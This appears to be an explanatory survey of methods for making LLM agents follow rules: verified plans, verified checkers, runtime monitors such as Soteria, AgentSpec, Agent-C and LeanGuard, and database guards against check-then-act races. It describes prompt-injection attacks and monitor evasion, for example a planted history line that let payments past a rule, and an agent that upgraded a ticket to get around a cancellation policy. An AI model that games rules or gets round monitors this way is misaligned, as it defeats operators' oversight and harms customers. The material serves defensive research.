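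Soteria also has a strict mode for high-stakes work, in which the agent can make only the calls that the plan permits at that point. If the customer asks about a second reservation halfway through a cancellation, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup, which worklist mode would allow. Strict mode accepts only fully verified plans, while worklist mode can run a partly verified one if the retries run out. In that case, the agent's prompt lists the unproved rules as warnings, and only the monitor guarantees that the agent follows those rules.

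### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks involving files, documents and terminal commands. They compared Soteria with four baselines: no enforcement, a language model that judged each call, and the runtime monitors AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. With Soteria, 100% of runs were free of violations, compared with at most 93% for any baseline.

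The table shows the safe success rate, in per cent, of the best baseline for each model and then of Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

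The unrounded gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The largest was for Opus on retail tasks, because without Soteria it often collected everything it needed to change an order and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected type of change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With a plan that named the next change, it did so every time. An unverified plan might have helped in much the same way.

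The researchers also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. With an unverified plan, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations and Gemini 27. Adding verification and sub-plans reduced the counts only to 12 and 22, and adding the monitor then reduced both to zero. Most of the improvement in compliance therefore came from the monitor rather than the proof.

The monitor's blocks did not reduce the number of tasks completed. Gemini completed 62% of tasks with or without the monitor, but without it, over a third of the completed tasks involved a violation. GPT-5.4-mini's completion rate rose from 54% to 60% with the monitor. This suggests that after a block, the agents usually found a permitted way to finish the task. The study did not test the same monitor without a plan, so it is unclear how much the plan helped them do this. The two baseline monitors had no plan and did worse,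 but they also let some violations through.

Some of the gains are less certain than they appear in the table. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks five times, with three retries instead of eight, Soteria's average safe success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference could be due to chance. Soteria again had no violations in any run.

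Enforcement also lowered the completion rate on some tasks. Opus completed 30.2% of the file and document tasks without enforcement, including those in which it broke a rule, and 18.6% with Soteria. On airline tasks, Soteria cost roughly two to seven times as much per task as running the same model without enforcement, because it writes a new plan at each turn. The file and document tasks need only one plan, and Soteria was cheaper on them for all four models.

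Even with Soteria, Opus failed 12% of the airline tasks without breaking any rule. A plan to cancel the wrong reservation could pass all three checks. To rule that out, someone would have to write a formal goal for each task, as in Meijer's deletion example.

Soteria's plan proofs provide a guarantee for the whole task, which Dantas and colleagues had not found in any earlier system. The guarantee covers only compliance with rules and depends on the assumptions discussed below.

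### VeriGuard: proving the checker correct

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply verification to the program that checks the agent's actions, and leave the plan unverified. The process starts with a request in ordinary language, such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". The preparation happens before the agent starts work:

1. A language model writes a Python function that takes facts about a proposed action and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. It also writes the conditions that the function must satisfy.
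2. The model looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading.
3. The model writes test cases and revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function p meets its contract, {C_pre} p {C_post}. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise its work.

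For the storage agent, the function could take as inputs whether a job refers to f, whether f is locked, whether the owner has approved the deletion, and whether that approval has expired. Nagini could then prove that the function returns "allow" only for the right combination of inputs.

When the agent proposes a deletion, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the four facts, which the function uses to make its decision. The proof covers the function's logic but not the facts, so if the model misreads a lock record, the function will allow a wrong deletion even though its logic is correct. The model that fills in the facts is therefore part of the trusted base. Soteria's monitor avoids this dependence for its rules about calls because it takes the arguments and results directly from the trace.

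Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark in which attackers use hidden instructions and tampered memories to make agents misuse their tools. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 50% to 64% of the time, depending on the model. VeriGuard reduced this to 0% for all four models, but so did a simple guardrail that asked a language model whether each action was allowed. Agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard, with average success rates of 57.1% to 85.1%, compared with 40.2% to 68.3% for the simple guardrail.

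These tests provide little evidence about the value of the proof itself, because when the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. A proof would matter more for rules with many interacting conditions, where a few tests could easily miss a mistake.

VeriGuard also did well at enforcing access permissions, making no errors on a benchmark about access to hospital records. On a second benchmark, which tested whether users were allowed to perform certain web tasks, it caught 99% to 100% of forbidden actions, but about 5% to 9% of its refusals blocked allowed actions. The 99% result means that a forbidden action can get past the system despite the verification step.

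VeriGuard's results depended heavily on how it responded to a violation. Stopping the whole task prevented every attack but left no tasks completed. Halting only the offending tool call, without an explanation, gave a task success rate of 44.6%. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised this to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded because the agent could ignore the warning. Halting the call and also asking for a new plan in this way gave 63.3% with no successful attacks. Soteria's monitor also gives an explanation when it blocks.

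### What the proof assumes

Soteria's proofs depend on accurate tool contracts. A language model drafted these from the tools' definitions and comments, and He and colleagues then checked them by hand. Such descriptions are often unreliable. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and found a mismatch in 9.93% of cases. This figure is an estimate because a language model made the comparisons.

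Some mismatches are undeclared side effects. Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool that is supposed to look up the weather but also stores the user's city and sends a report to an analytics service. Soteria's check on each result could miss such a change, because the change might not appear in the result.

A plan may also give a language model a step such as choosing flights with enough seats. During verification, Soteria assumes that the answer will meet a stated condition. At run time, it checks the actual answer, prompts the model again if necessary, and halts if the model keeps failing. *Lean4Agent* (2026), which verifies agent workflows in Lean, makes a similar assumption about each model step.

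The formulas must also capture the rules' intent. In one run without enforcement, an agent upgraded a ticket to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. He and colleagues consider this a workaround that the airline does not permit. Yet their formula requires only that an earlier lookup showed a business ticket. An agent that upgraded the ticket, looked up the reservation again and made the flown check could satisfy all their airline formulas.

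The proof also assumes that what the agent read is still true when it acts. One of the retail formulas allows a cancellation if any earlier lookup of the order returned "pending", even if a later lookup returned "shipped".

Finally, the agent has to follow the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent under different plans, usually some version of finding a bug, reproducing it, fixing it and testing the fix. Given the standard plan, GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction step, and DeepSeek-V3 often left out steps or changed their order. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced these departures. The plans were instructions that nothing enforced, so the study shows what can happen if a company verifies a plan and then only asks the agent to follow it.

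### Why both systems check again at run time

Soteria's monitor covers cases that its plan proof does not, such as when the agent departs from the plan or when Soteria could verify only part of it. VeriGuard has to check at run time because its function can't evaluate an action until the agent proposes it. Meijer compares this to programming languages such as Java, which check much of a program before it runs but check list positions during the run because they may not be known earlier.

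These runtime checks can be fast. Soteria's monitor searches the trace for the calls that a rule requires, without running a solver. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini, the median step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it, because early blocks prevented long sequences of mistaken calls.

A monitor alone could enforce the airline's limit on certificates, but it would block the booking only after the agent had cancelled the old flight. Checking the plan first finds the error while the customer still has a ticket. But a runtime check that uses the same formulas and earlier readings as the proof can repeat its mistakes. If the order shipped after the lookup, both Soteria's plan proof and its monitor would accept the cancellation.

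## How does a runtime monitor decide whether an action may proceed?

A *runtime monitor* is a program outside the model that checks each proposed call and lets it run only if the call satisfies the rules. In tests of Soteria, the monitor removed the violations that remained with verified plans.

For prohibitions, the guarantee follows by induction. The agent's history starts empty and breaks no rule. The monitor then allows a call only if adding it to the history would break no rule. So the history never breaks a rule, however long the agent runs. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it holds even if the model is badly trained or an attacker controls it.

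### What blocking can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has to decide from the steps so far. Stopping a run rules out every way it could have continued, so stopping is justified only if every continuation would break the rule. Safety properties are defined by having such a point, after which no continuation can satisfy the rule, and Schneider concluded that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. They cannot enforce a liveness property such as "every approved request eventually gets an answer", because an answer could still come later, so stopping the agent is never justified.

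A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, because it can enforce only those whose violation it can prevent. For example, if a customer's data must be erased within thirty days, blocking the agent's calls does not keep the deadline from passing.

In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors that can also insert actions or hold them back. Such monitors can enforce more properties, including some liveness properties. For example, if every deletion needs an entry in an audit log, the monitor can write the entry itself. It could also hold back a flight cancellation until the agent proposes a valid new booking, then release both. But holding calls back is awkward with a language model, which often needs the result of one call before it can choose the next.

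Robotics researchers had already built monitors of this kind, which they call *shields*. A shield blocks a controller's unsafe action or replaces it with a safe one. It has to account for more than the next moment, because a robot driving at full speed towards a staircase breaks no rule until it is too close to brake. The designers work backwards through a model of the environment to find the states from which the robot can still stay safe, and the shield blocks any action that would take the robot out of those states. This requires a good model of how the world responds, which is easier to write for a robot's brakes than for a company where anyone may submit a job at any time.

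### AgentSpec: a trigger, a check and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing a monitor's rules. Each rule names an event, one or more conditions and a response. A rule for the storage agent could be:

```
rule @keep_files_in_use
trigger delete_file
check has_job_reference
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent proposes a deletion, AgentSpec runs `has_job_reference`, a Python function that the developer supplies. If the function returns true, AgentSpec applies the rule's response, which can be to end the task, ask the user, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. Rules can apply before an action, after a change of state, or when the agent tries to finish. A rule that applies when the agent tries to finish could run a step the agent missed, which is a simple case of inserting an action.

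The checks take about one to three milliseconds, while an average run of the coding agent in the tests took 25.4 seconds. But the protection depends on the developer's functions being correct, which the paper does not prove. A function that looks for deletions by searching a program for `os.system("rm")` would miss deletions done in another way.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three domains, without naming the language model behind their agents. On RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of 750 risky coding requests, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of them. The 58 programs in two of the categories did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those, the rules flagged 91%. Most of the remaining misses were in the side-channel vulnerability category, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. The researchers also judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless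 and let them run.

On SafeAgentBench, which tests household robots, the agent without rules completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the category. With rules it completed none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which let the robot pour liquid only onto listed objects such as houseplants, covered 96 of the hazards. In eight traffic scenarios, a self-driving system that had broken the law obeyed it every time once the rules were added.

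People wrote these rules after reading the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. One of its rules for the robot banned all pouring, which would protect the laptop but also stop the robot from watering the houseplant.

### Agent-C: checking a call while the model writes it

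Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which handles rules about the order of calls and comes with a proof. The storage agent's rule about lock checks would be

Before(delete_file(f), True, check_lock(g), g = f ∧ output = "unlocked")

Agent-C translates this into a logical formula: for every time t at which the agent deletes f, there is an earlier time t′ at which it called check_lock on f and got "unlocked". A rule can also refer to a tool's current state, which Agent-C reads through functions that the tool's developers provide.

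It then uses an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether any choice of values can make a formula true. With a model whose word probabilities are accessible, a call goes through these steps:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C erases it and the model tries again.
3. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads any state that the rules mention.
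4. It gives the solver the calls made so far, the proposed call and the rules. Future calls are left open, so the solver looks for any way to complete the run without breaking a rule.
5. If the solver finds one, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C erases the call back to the tool's name, and the model writes another.

Agent-C's solver checks whether any continuation could make the run acceptable. If none could, Agent-C refuses the call, which matches Schneider's criterion. For example, if the agent tries to delete f without having checked its lock, no later action could put the check before the deletion. Agent-C also refuses the call if the solver runs out of time. After a fixed number of attempts, it replaces the call with a harmless one that records an error.

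An agent can leave an obligation unmet despite Agent-C's guarantee. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. The solver lets the agent open a file because the agent might close it later. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. The theorem covers every run that ends in the normal state, but it doesn't guarantee that a run will end that way, so the file may stay open.

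Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. No run with Agent-C had any violations. The table gives the percentage of runs that had no violations without a monitor, then the safe success rate, also in per cent, without and with Agent-C.

| Model | Retail, violation-free | Retail, safe success | Airline, violation-free | Airline, safe success |
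|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5 | 11.3 → 42.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 → 39.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7 | 25.5 → 53.3 | 35.3 | 17.3 → 35.8 |
| GPT-5 | 91.9 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 71.3 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 → 43.5 |

The small open models gained most, because they broke rules in most of their runs without a monitor. The two commercial models improved modestly. But when simulated customers tried to talk the agent into a forbidden action, Sonnet carried out the harmful request in 5 of 17 retail tasks without a monitor and in none with Agent-C. With AgentSpec, which had the same policies written in its own language, Qwen3-32B still broke them in about 16% of retail runs, though AgentSpec's safe success rate on airline tasks was slightly higher than Agent-C's (38.7%).

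Commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities that step-by-step erasure needs, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts again. This gives the same guarantee but works less well and generates more text. On retail tasks, Qwen3-8B had a safe success rate of 36.5% with prompting again, compared with 42.1% with erasure, and prompting again produced about two-thirds more text per step. Even with erasure, Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per task, compared with 333 without a monitor.

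Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the state of the tools, which is untrue of the storage company's systems.

### LeanGuard: a checker with its own proof

A monitor can contain bugs like any other program. If the code that evaluates "not revoked since" overlooked the most recent event, it could approve a deletion just after the owner withdrew permission. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by writing the monitor in Lean and proving that its decisions match the definition of the rules.

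LeanGuard has three kinds of rules. A *permit* makes an action possible, a *requirement* must hold in addition, and a *forbid* blocks the action outright. The decision is

allow ⇔ some permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no forbid holds ∧ no rule fails to evaluate

The last condition covers missing data. Datalog treats a missing fact as false, but LeanGuard treats it as an error and denies the call.

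Rules can look back over the history with three operators: PREVIOUS (at the last relevant event), ONCE (at some earlier event) and SINCE, which works like the operator S in linear temporal logic. The company's rule about approvals becomes

¬revoke(f) SINCE approve(f)

Suppose the owner of f approves its deletion at 9:00 and revokes the approval at 10:00. At 11:00 the agent proposes delete_file(f). A program called an *adapter* reads the job table and the clock, but it can't read the locks because the lock service is down. LeanGuard keeps its own record of approvals and revocations. It denies the call and returns the two rules that failed, with a plain-language hint that the agent needs the owner's approval. The agent asks the owner, who approves again at 11:15. By 11:20 the lock service is working, and the agent repeats its call.

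| Rule | 11:00 | 11:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit: the agent may use delete_file | true | true |
| Requirement: no job refers to f | true | true |
| Requirement: f is not locked | error | true |
| Requirement: approved and not revoked since | false | true |
| Requirement: the approval has not expired | true | true |
| Decision | deny | allow |

LeanGuard evaluates SINCE by working back from the newest event. At 11:00 it reaches the revocation before an approval, so the rule is false. At 11:20 it reaches the new approval first, so the rule is true.

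Before the deletion runs, LeanGuard records that it has sent the call. If the reply is lost, LeanGuard treats the outcome as unknown and does not repeat the call automatically. It also ties a user's confirmation to one exact action and one version of the state, so an approval to delete f does not authorize deleting another file or deleting f again.

Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every possible history, the program returns "allow" only when the rules, as defined in temporal logic, permit the call. Lean checks the proof once, when the developers build the policy, so this check doesn't delay individual calls. The proof doesn't cover the adapter or the wording of the hint.

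### What LeanGuard blocked, and at what cost

The researchers tested five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with retail, airline and telecom tasks. Without a monitor, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the state, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. LeanGuard is designed to block all such calls, and none went through when it was used.

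Task success was 72.7% without a monitor and fell to 68.9% when LeanGuard's message stated only that the call had not been run. When the message also included the failed rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, which did not differ significantly from the rate without a monitor. Agents that received this explanation repeated blocked calls less often and later carried out 9.1% of the denied actions correctly, compared with 5.5% for agents that did not receive it.

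Performance fell mostly on retail tasks, by about eight percentage points. One LeanGuard rule let the agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and may explain part of the drop.

The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against attacks. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks through instructions hidden in data from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the researchers gave the agents read-only permission, so the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom results are more informative because few legitimate telecom tasks require changes. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%.

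### Why generic rules fired on harmless runs

Writing separate rules for every tool takes a lot of work, so a company might prefer a few general ones. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests five such rules. Each requires earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deletions, disabling protections, payments, sending data out, and controlling devices or settings. The rules are written in a temporal logic with variables and time limits, and an existing monitor, MonPoly, checks recorded runs against them. No agent ran during the study, so it measured how often the rules fired, not how an agent would respond to a block.

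The runs came mainly from two benchmarks. AgentDojo plants hostile instructions in the data that an agent reads, and STAC contains chains of calls that each look harmless until the last one does damage. The rules fired on 71.8% of the 483 STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo. They also fired on 36 of 123 harmless GPT-4o runs (29.3%), which is far too many for automatic blocking.

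In AgentDojo, the user writes only one message, at the start, so none of the 6,899 recorded runs contains a later message approving a proposed action. A rule that requires approval therefore fires on every risky action, and a simple list of forbidden words would have worked as well. Banking tasks were affected most because an assistant that pays bills has to make payments. The rules fired on 79.2% of harmless banking runs, compared with 11.1% of travel runs. Neither benchmark records when events happen, so rules such as "consent within the last 24 hours" could not be tested on them.

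MonPoly and two other monitoring programs, one of them with a machine-checked proof, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains, so the programs were not at fault. The same rules might do much better on τ-bench, where the agent has to ask the user before it changes anything. The user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of the benchmark's 1,980 recorded runs.

When the researchers replaced the rule "no payment without approval" with the more specific "no payment to anyone who has not appeared in the account's records", false alarms on banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The new rule depends on the history, which an attacker can write to. When the researchers planted one line that listed the attacker's account as a known payee, 94% of the flagged payments passed. They fixed this by accepting a payee only from the answer to a lookup that the agent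 had made. None of the planted lines then worked, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who controlled the lookup service could still get through.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the data source, an approval number, and the state before and after. A company that wants to enforce rules that depend on past events would need most of these fields in its own logs.

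### What a monitor's guarantee assumes

Every effect has to pass through the monitor. In LeanGuard's DTap tests, 289 attacks still succeeded, although LeanGuard did not allow a state-changing call in any of them. Most of the harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a false amount on a bill or a manipulated diagnosis. A monitor that checks only tool calls cannot block such messages.

A tool that can run any command on the server causes a similar problem. The storage agent could use it to delete files without calling `delete_file`, so the monitor would have to work out what each command does. LeanGuard blocks commands whose effects it cannot determine. That preserves the guarantee, but the company may do better to replace the tool with several narrower ones.

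The adapter must report the state accurately, which it cannot do from an outdated copy of the job table. In the τ²-bench tests, a language model replaced the screen on which customers confirm an action, and it sometimes produced a confirmation that the customer had not given. The proof still held in those runs because it assumes that confirmations are genuine. Even accurate facts can become outdated between the check and the action.

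The formal rules must match the company's intended policy. A model drafted LeanGuard's rules for τ²-bench from the written policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand. A second model then looked for breaches of the written policies and flagged 6.5% of the runs that had explained denials, although every call in them had satisfied the formal rules. Some flags were the second model's mistakes, and others concerned requirements that nobody had formalised.

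### Should a task need evidence to count as finished?

Ng and colleagues argue that companies should build safety into the software around the model as a *runtime contract*, rather than depend on training for it. Half of the contract is preventive and includes monitors, permissions and isolated test environments. The other half requires evidence, so the software accepts a task as complete only when the record of the run contains proof that a program can check.

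They distinguish soft evidence, such as an agent's statement that the tests passed, from hard evidence, such as a fresh run of the tests. For a software fix, the contract might require the changed lines, the test command, its result and the identifier of the saved version. For the storage agent, it could require a listing that shows f is gone and every other file is still there. Each entry in the record also carries a *hash*, a short code computed from that entry and the one before it, so changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong.

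This partly solves the problem of obligations, because the software can treat a task as unfinished until the agent has met them.

Ng and colleagues reviewed 52 incidents involving agents and language models between 2016 and 2026. They judged that controls outside the model could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. They made these judgements in hindsight, when it is easier to identify a missing control. They also didn't count the legitimate actions that the same controls would have blocked.

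A review of public documentation for twelve agent systems suggests that companies already collect much of the evidence but seldom require it before a task counts as complete. Eleven systems recorded the output of tools and nine recorded changes to files. Only two clearly required evidence: GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which relies on the developer's automated tests, and OSWorld, which is a benchmark and not a product.

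Preventive controls are more common in commercial products. Anthropic's Claude Code lets developers list which calls to allow, refuse or refer to a person, and attach a program that runs before each call and can block it. In December 2025, Amazon announced a rule engine for its Bedrock AgentCore service that checks agents' calls against rules written in Cedar, a language for access permissions. Like LeanGuard, Cedar denies a request unless a rule permits it, and any rule that forbids the request takes priority. However, Cedar evaluates each request separately. To enforce "not revoked since", the company would have to track approvals elsewhere and include their status with each request.

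One objection to runtime contracts is that writing evidence requirements for every kind of task takes a lot of work. Ng and colleagues call this a one-time engineering job, which seems optimistic because tools and company rules keep changing. Another objection is that creative work has no checkable standard. They reply that the contract should cover an action's effects rather than the quality of the writing. A program can't judge whether an email is well written, but it can check the recipient, attachments and approval before the agent sends it.

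A more basic objection is that a sufficiently capable model might get around any external control. Ng and colleagues answer that such a model could also behave well in tests and badly afterwards, so training would not be enough either. This is a good argument against relying on training alone, but it doesn't show that external controls would stop such a model.

Hard evidence can also be wrong. In one cited study, 7.8% of the software fixes that passed a benchmark's tests failed the developers' full test suite. Evidence about an action's result also arrives after the action. A listing that shows the wrong file missing would stop the storage agent from reporting success, but the file would already be gone.

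## What if the state changes between the check and the action?

Even if a monitor correctly confirms that no job refers to f, a new job that refers to f can arrive before the storage system deletes the file. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) race. In 1996, Bishop and Dilger described how to look for such races in programs that access files.

In an ordinary program, the gap between check and action often lasts less than a millisecond. For an agent, it lasts seconds, or minutes if the model reasons at length or makes other calls first, and the minimum error rate rises as the gap gets longer.

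### How many tasks are exposed?

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench from AgentDojo's banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. They removed the planted attacks and any task with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66 tasks. After reading the correct sequence of calls for each task, they judged that in 56 of them a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. Such a change could cause a wrong action, but the count doesn't measure how often that would happen.

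Lilienthal and Hong then tried three defences. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, which they attribute to the requests being too explicit to leave the agent much choice. A request such as "reply to the latest email" requires the agent to read something and then act, however it is worded.

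The second defence looks for risky pairs of tools. GPT-4o labelled the pairs from the tools' descriptions, and a monitor stopped the agent when it was about to complete a risky pair. This defence detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences among the benchmark's own solutions and 14% among the agent's plans.

The third defence, *tool fusing*, worked better. It combines a check and an action into one tool, so the model doesn't run between them. On the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. If harmful changes arrive once an hour, the expected number of wrong actions falls from about 4.7 to 0.2 in 10,000. The paper calls the fused tools atomic, which normally means indivisible, but another program can still act during the remaining 0.07 seconds.

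### How databases close the gap

Database designers have dealt with this problem for decades. Suppose the storage system keeps one row for each file, with its lock, its approval and a version number that goes up whenever the row changes. The agent read the row for f at version 17. With a *version check*, the deletion becomes

```
UPDATE files SET deleted = true
WHERE id = 'f' AND version = 17
```

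If another program has changed the row, its version is now 18, so the command matches nothing and has no effect. Many web services offer the same check through the standard If-Match header.

A *conditional write* checks the rule itself instead of a version number, for example `AND locked = false AND approved = true`. The database evaluates the condition and changes the row in one indivisible step. Version checks and conditional writes are both *commit guards* because the database evaluates them as it writes.

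A program can also take a *lock* on the row, which makes other programs wait until it has finished reading and writing. Or it can group its reads and writes into a *serialisable transaction*. The database then guarantees that the transactions that succeed have the same result as if they had run one at a time in some order. If two transactions conflict, the database cancels one, and its program must try again.

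These methods work best when the protected step is short. If the agent held a lock while the model generated its output, other programs might have to wait for minutes. It is usually better to protect only the final check and write.

### Harmful and harmless changes

A version check blocks the deletion after any change to the row, even if someone only corrected a spelling mistake in the file's description. Zheng and colleagues built a test system, ShiftGuard, to measure how many correct actions each kind of guard blocks. It covers sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file, granting a role and disabling a former employee's account.

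For each operation, the researchers paired changes that make the action wrong with similar changes that don't. One operation promotes a snapshot, which makes a saved copy of some data the official one. The agent read version 17 of the snapshot, which had passed validation. The table shows what three guards do after different changes. The *global epoch* guard uses one counter for the whole system, and the *predicate* guard is a conditional write.

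| Change before the write | Global epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation (version 18) | block | block | block |
| An audit field changes (version 18) | block | block | allow |
| Someone adds a monitoring note elsewhere (still version 17) | block | allow | allow |

The researchers implemented the operations in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and had a second program make the change between the check and the write. They ran 3,520 trials of each method: 1,600 with a harmful change, 1,600 with a harmless one and 320 with none. A separate program judged the results from the database's log.

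| Method | Unsafe writes | Benign blocks | Safe completions | Median time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 |
| Check, then direct write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 |
| Global epoch guard | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 0.13 |
| Version guard | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% | 0.10 |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 |
| Serialisable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 |
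| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 |

The researchers chose the mix of changes, so these rates don't measure how often such races occur in a real company. The 45.5% for direct writes is the share of trials with a harmful change, because the direct write went ahead in all of those trials. The comparison between guards is more useful. After a harmless change, the epoch guard always blocked the action, the version guard blocked it 80% of the time, and the predicate guard never blocked it.

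The predicate guard could not have completed every operation, because some harmful changes left no correct action to take. In other cases, another program had already done the work, and the researchers counted the trial as a safe completion when the guard blocked the duplicate. The row lock scored higher because it made the other program wait, so the agent's action took effect while it was still correct.

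Zheng and colleagues also ran a test in which changes arrived at random while the agents paused. With sixteen busy programs, a pause of 0.3 seconds and mostly harmful changes, 66% of direct writes were unsafe. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the share of attempts that the version guard blocked because of harmless changes rose from about 5% to nearly half. At 70%, the predicate guard safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version guard 33.5% and the epoch guard 3.5%.

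### Who supplies the version number?

A version guard works only if it compares the current version with the one the agent read. Some tools let the model write the version number as an argument, and models sometimes write the wrong one.

Suppose the agent reads f at version 17 but writes 18 in its call. If nothing has changed, the row is still at version 17, and the guard blocks a correct deletion. If the owner has revoked the approval since the read, the row is now at version 18, so the numbers match and the guard allows a deletion that is no longer approved.

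To measure this, Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small open models and replayed them with each guard. When the guard used the version number the model supplied, 4.9% of the decisions led to unsafe writes. Almost all of these came from Phi-4-mini. The version number differed from the one in its input in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B nearly always copied the number correctly. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, had an unsafe write rate of 14.8%, which rose to 31.7% when the researchers collected new proposals on different hardware.

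When the software around the model recorded the version at read time and passed it to the guard, the same proposals led to no unsafe writes. This also keeps the model out of the trusted base.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The predicate guard's zero covers only the conditions in its contract. The researchers tested it with five hazards that the contracts had left out:

- A new job refers to a file that the agent is about to delete.
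- An approval expires before the agent grants a role.
- Someone promotes a newer snapshot first.
- Someone else has started to replace the same password or key.
- The pool of workers runs out before the agent adds more to a job.

The predicate guard allowed the wrong action in every trial of all five hazards. The version and epoch guards blocked the three hazards that changed the target's own row, although nobody had written a rule about them. These guards missed the new reference and the exhausted pool because those changes were in other tables.

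A version guard therefore offers some protection against rules that a company forgot, but it also causes more benign blocks. This may be a good trade for rows that seldom change and actions that are hard to reverse. However, the protection is less complete than the test suggests. In the trial with the expired approval, a program marked the row as expired, which raised its version. A real approval may lapse at noon without changing any row, and a version guard would then miss the expiry, although the condition `approval_expiry > now()` would catch it.

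Zheng and colleagues also removed or corrupted clauses in the contracts. The guard let through every action whose permission had just been withdrawn, both when the permissions clause was missing and when it read from an outdated copy of the permissions. Removing the data integrity clause made no difference, because another clause covered the same cases.

### Repairing the file deletion

The new reference is the storage agent's own problem. The job table is separate from the file table, so a condition on f's row can't detect a new job. The obvious repair is to add a search of the job table to the deletion:

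```
UPDATE files SET deleted = true
WHERE id = 'f' AND locked = false
AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM jobs WHERE file = 'f')
```

This blocks the deletion if the job is already in the table when the command starts. It can still fail if the two programs overlap:

1. The scheduler locks f's row and adds a job that refers to f, but has not yet *committed*, so other programs can't see the job.
2. The deletion command starts. In PostgreSQL's default mode, a command works from a *snapshot*, a fixed view of the data that other programs had committed when the command began. The snapshot contains no job that refers to f.
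3. The deletion waits for the scheduler to release the lock.
4. The scheduler commits the job and releases the lock.
5. The deletion continues with its old snapshot and marks f as deleted. The new job now refers to a missing file.

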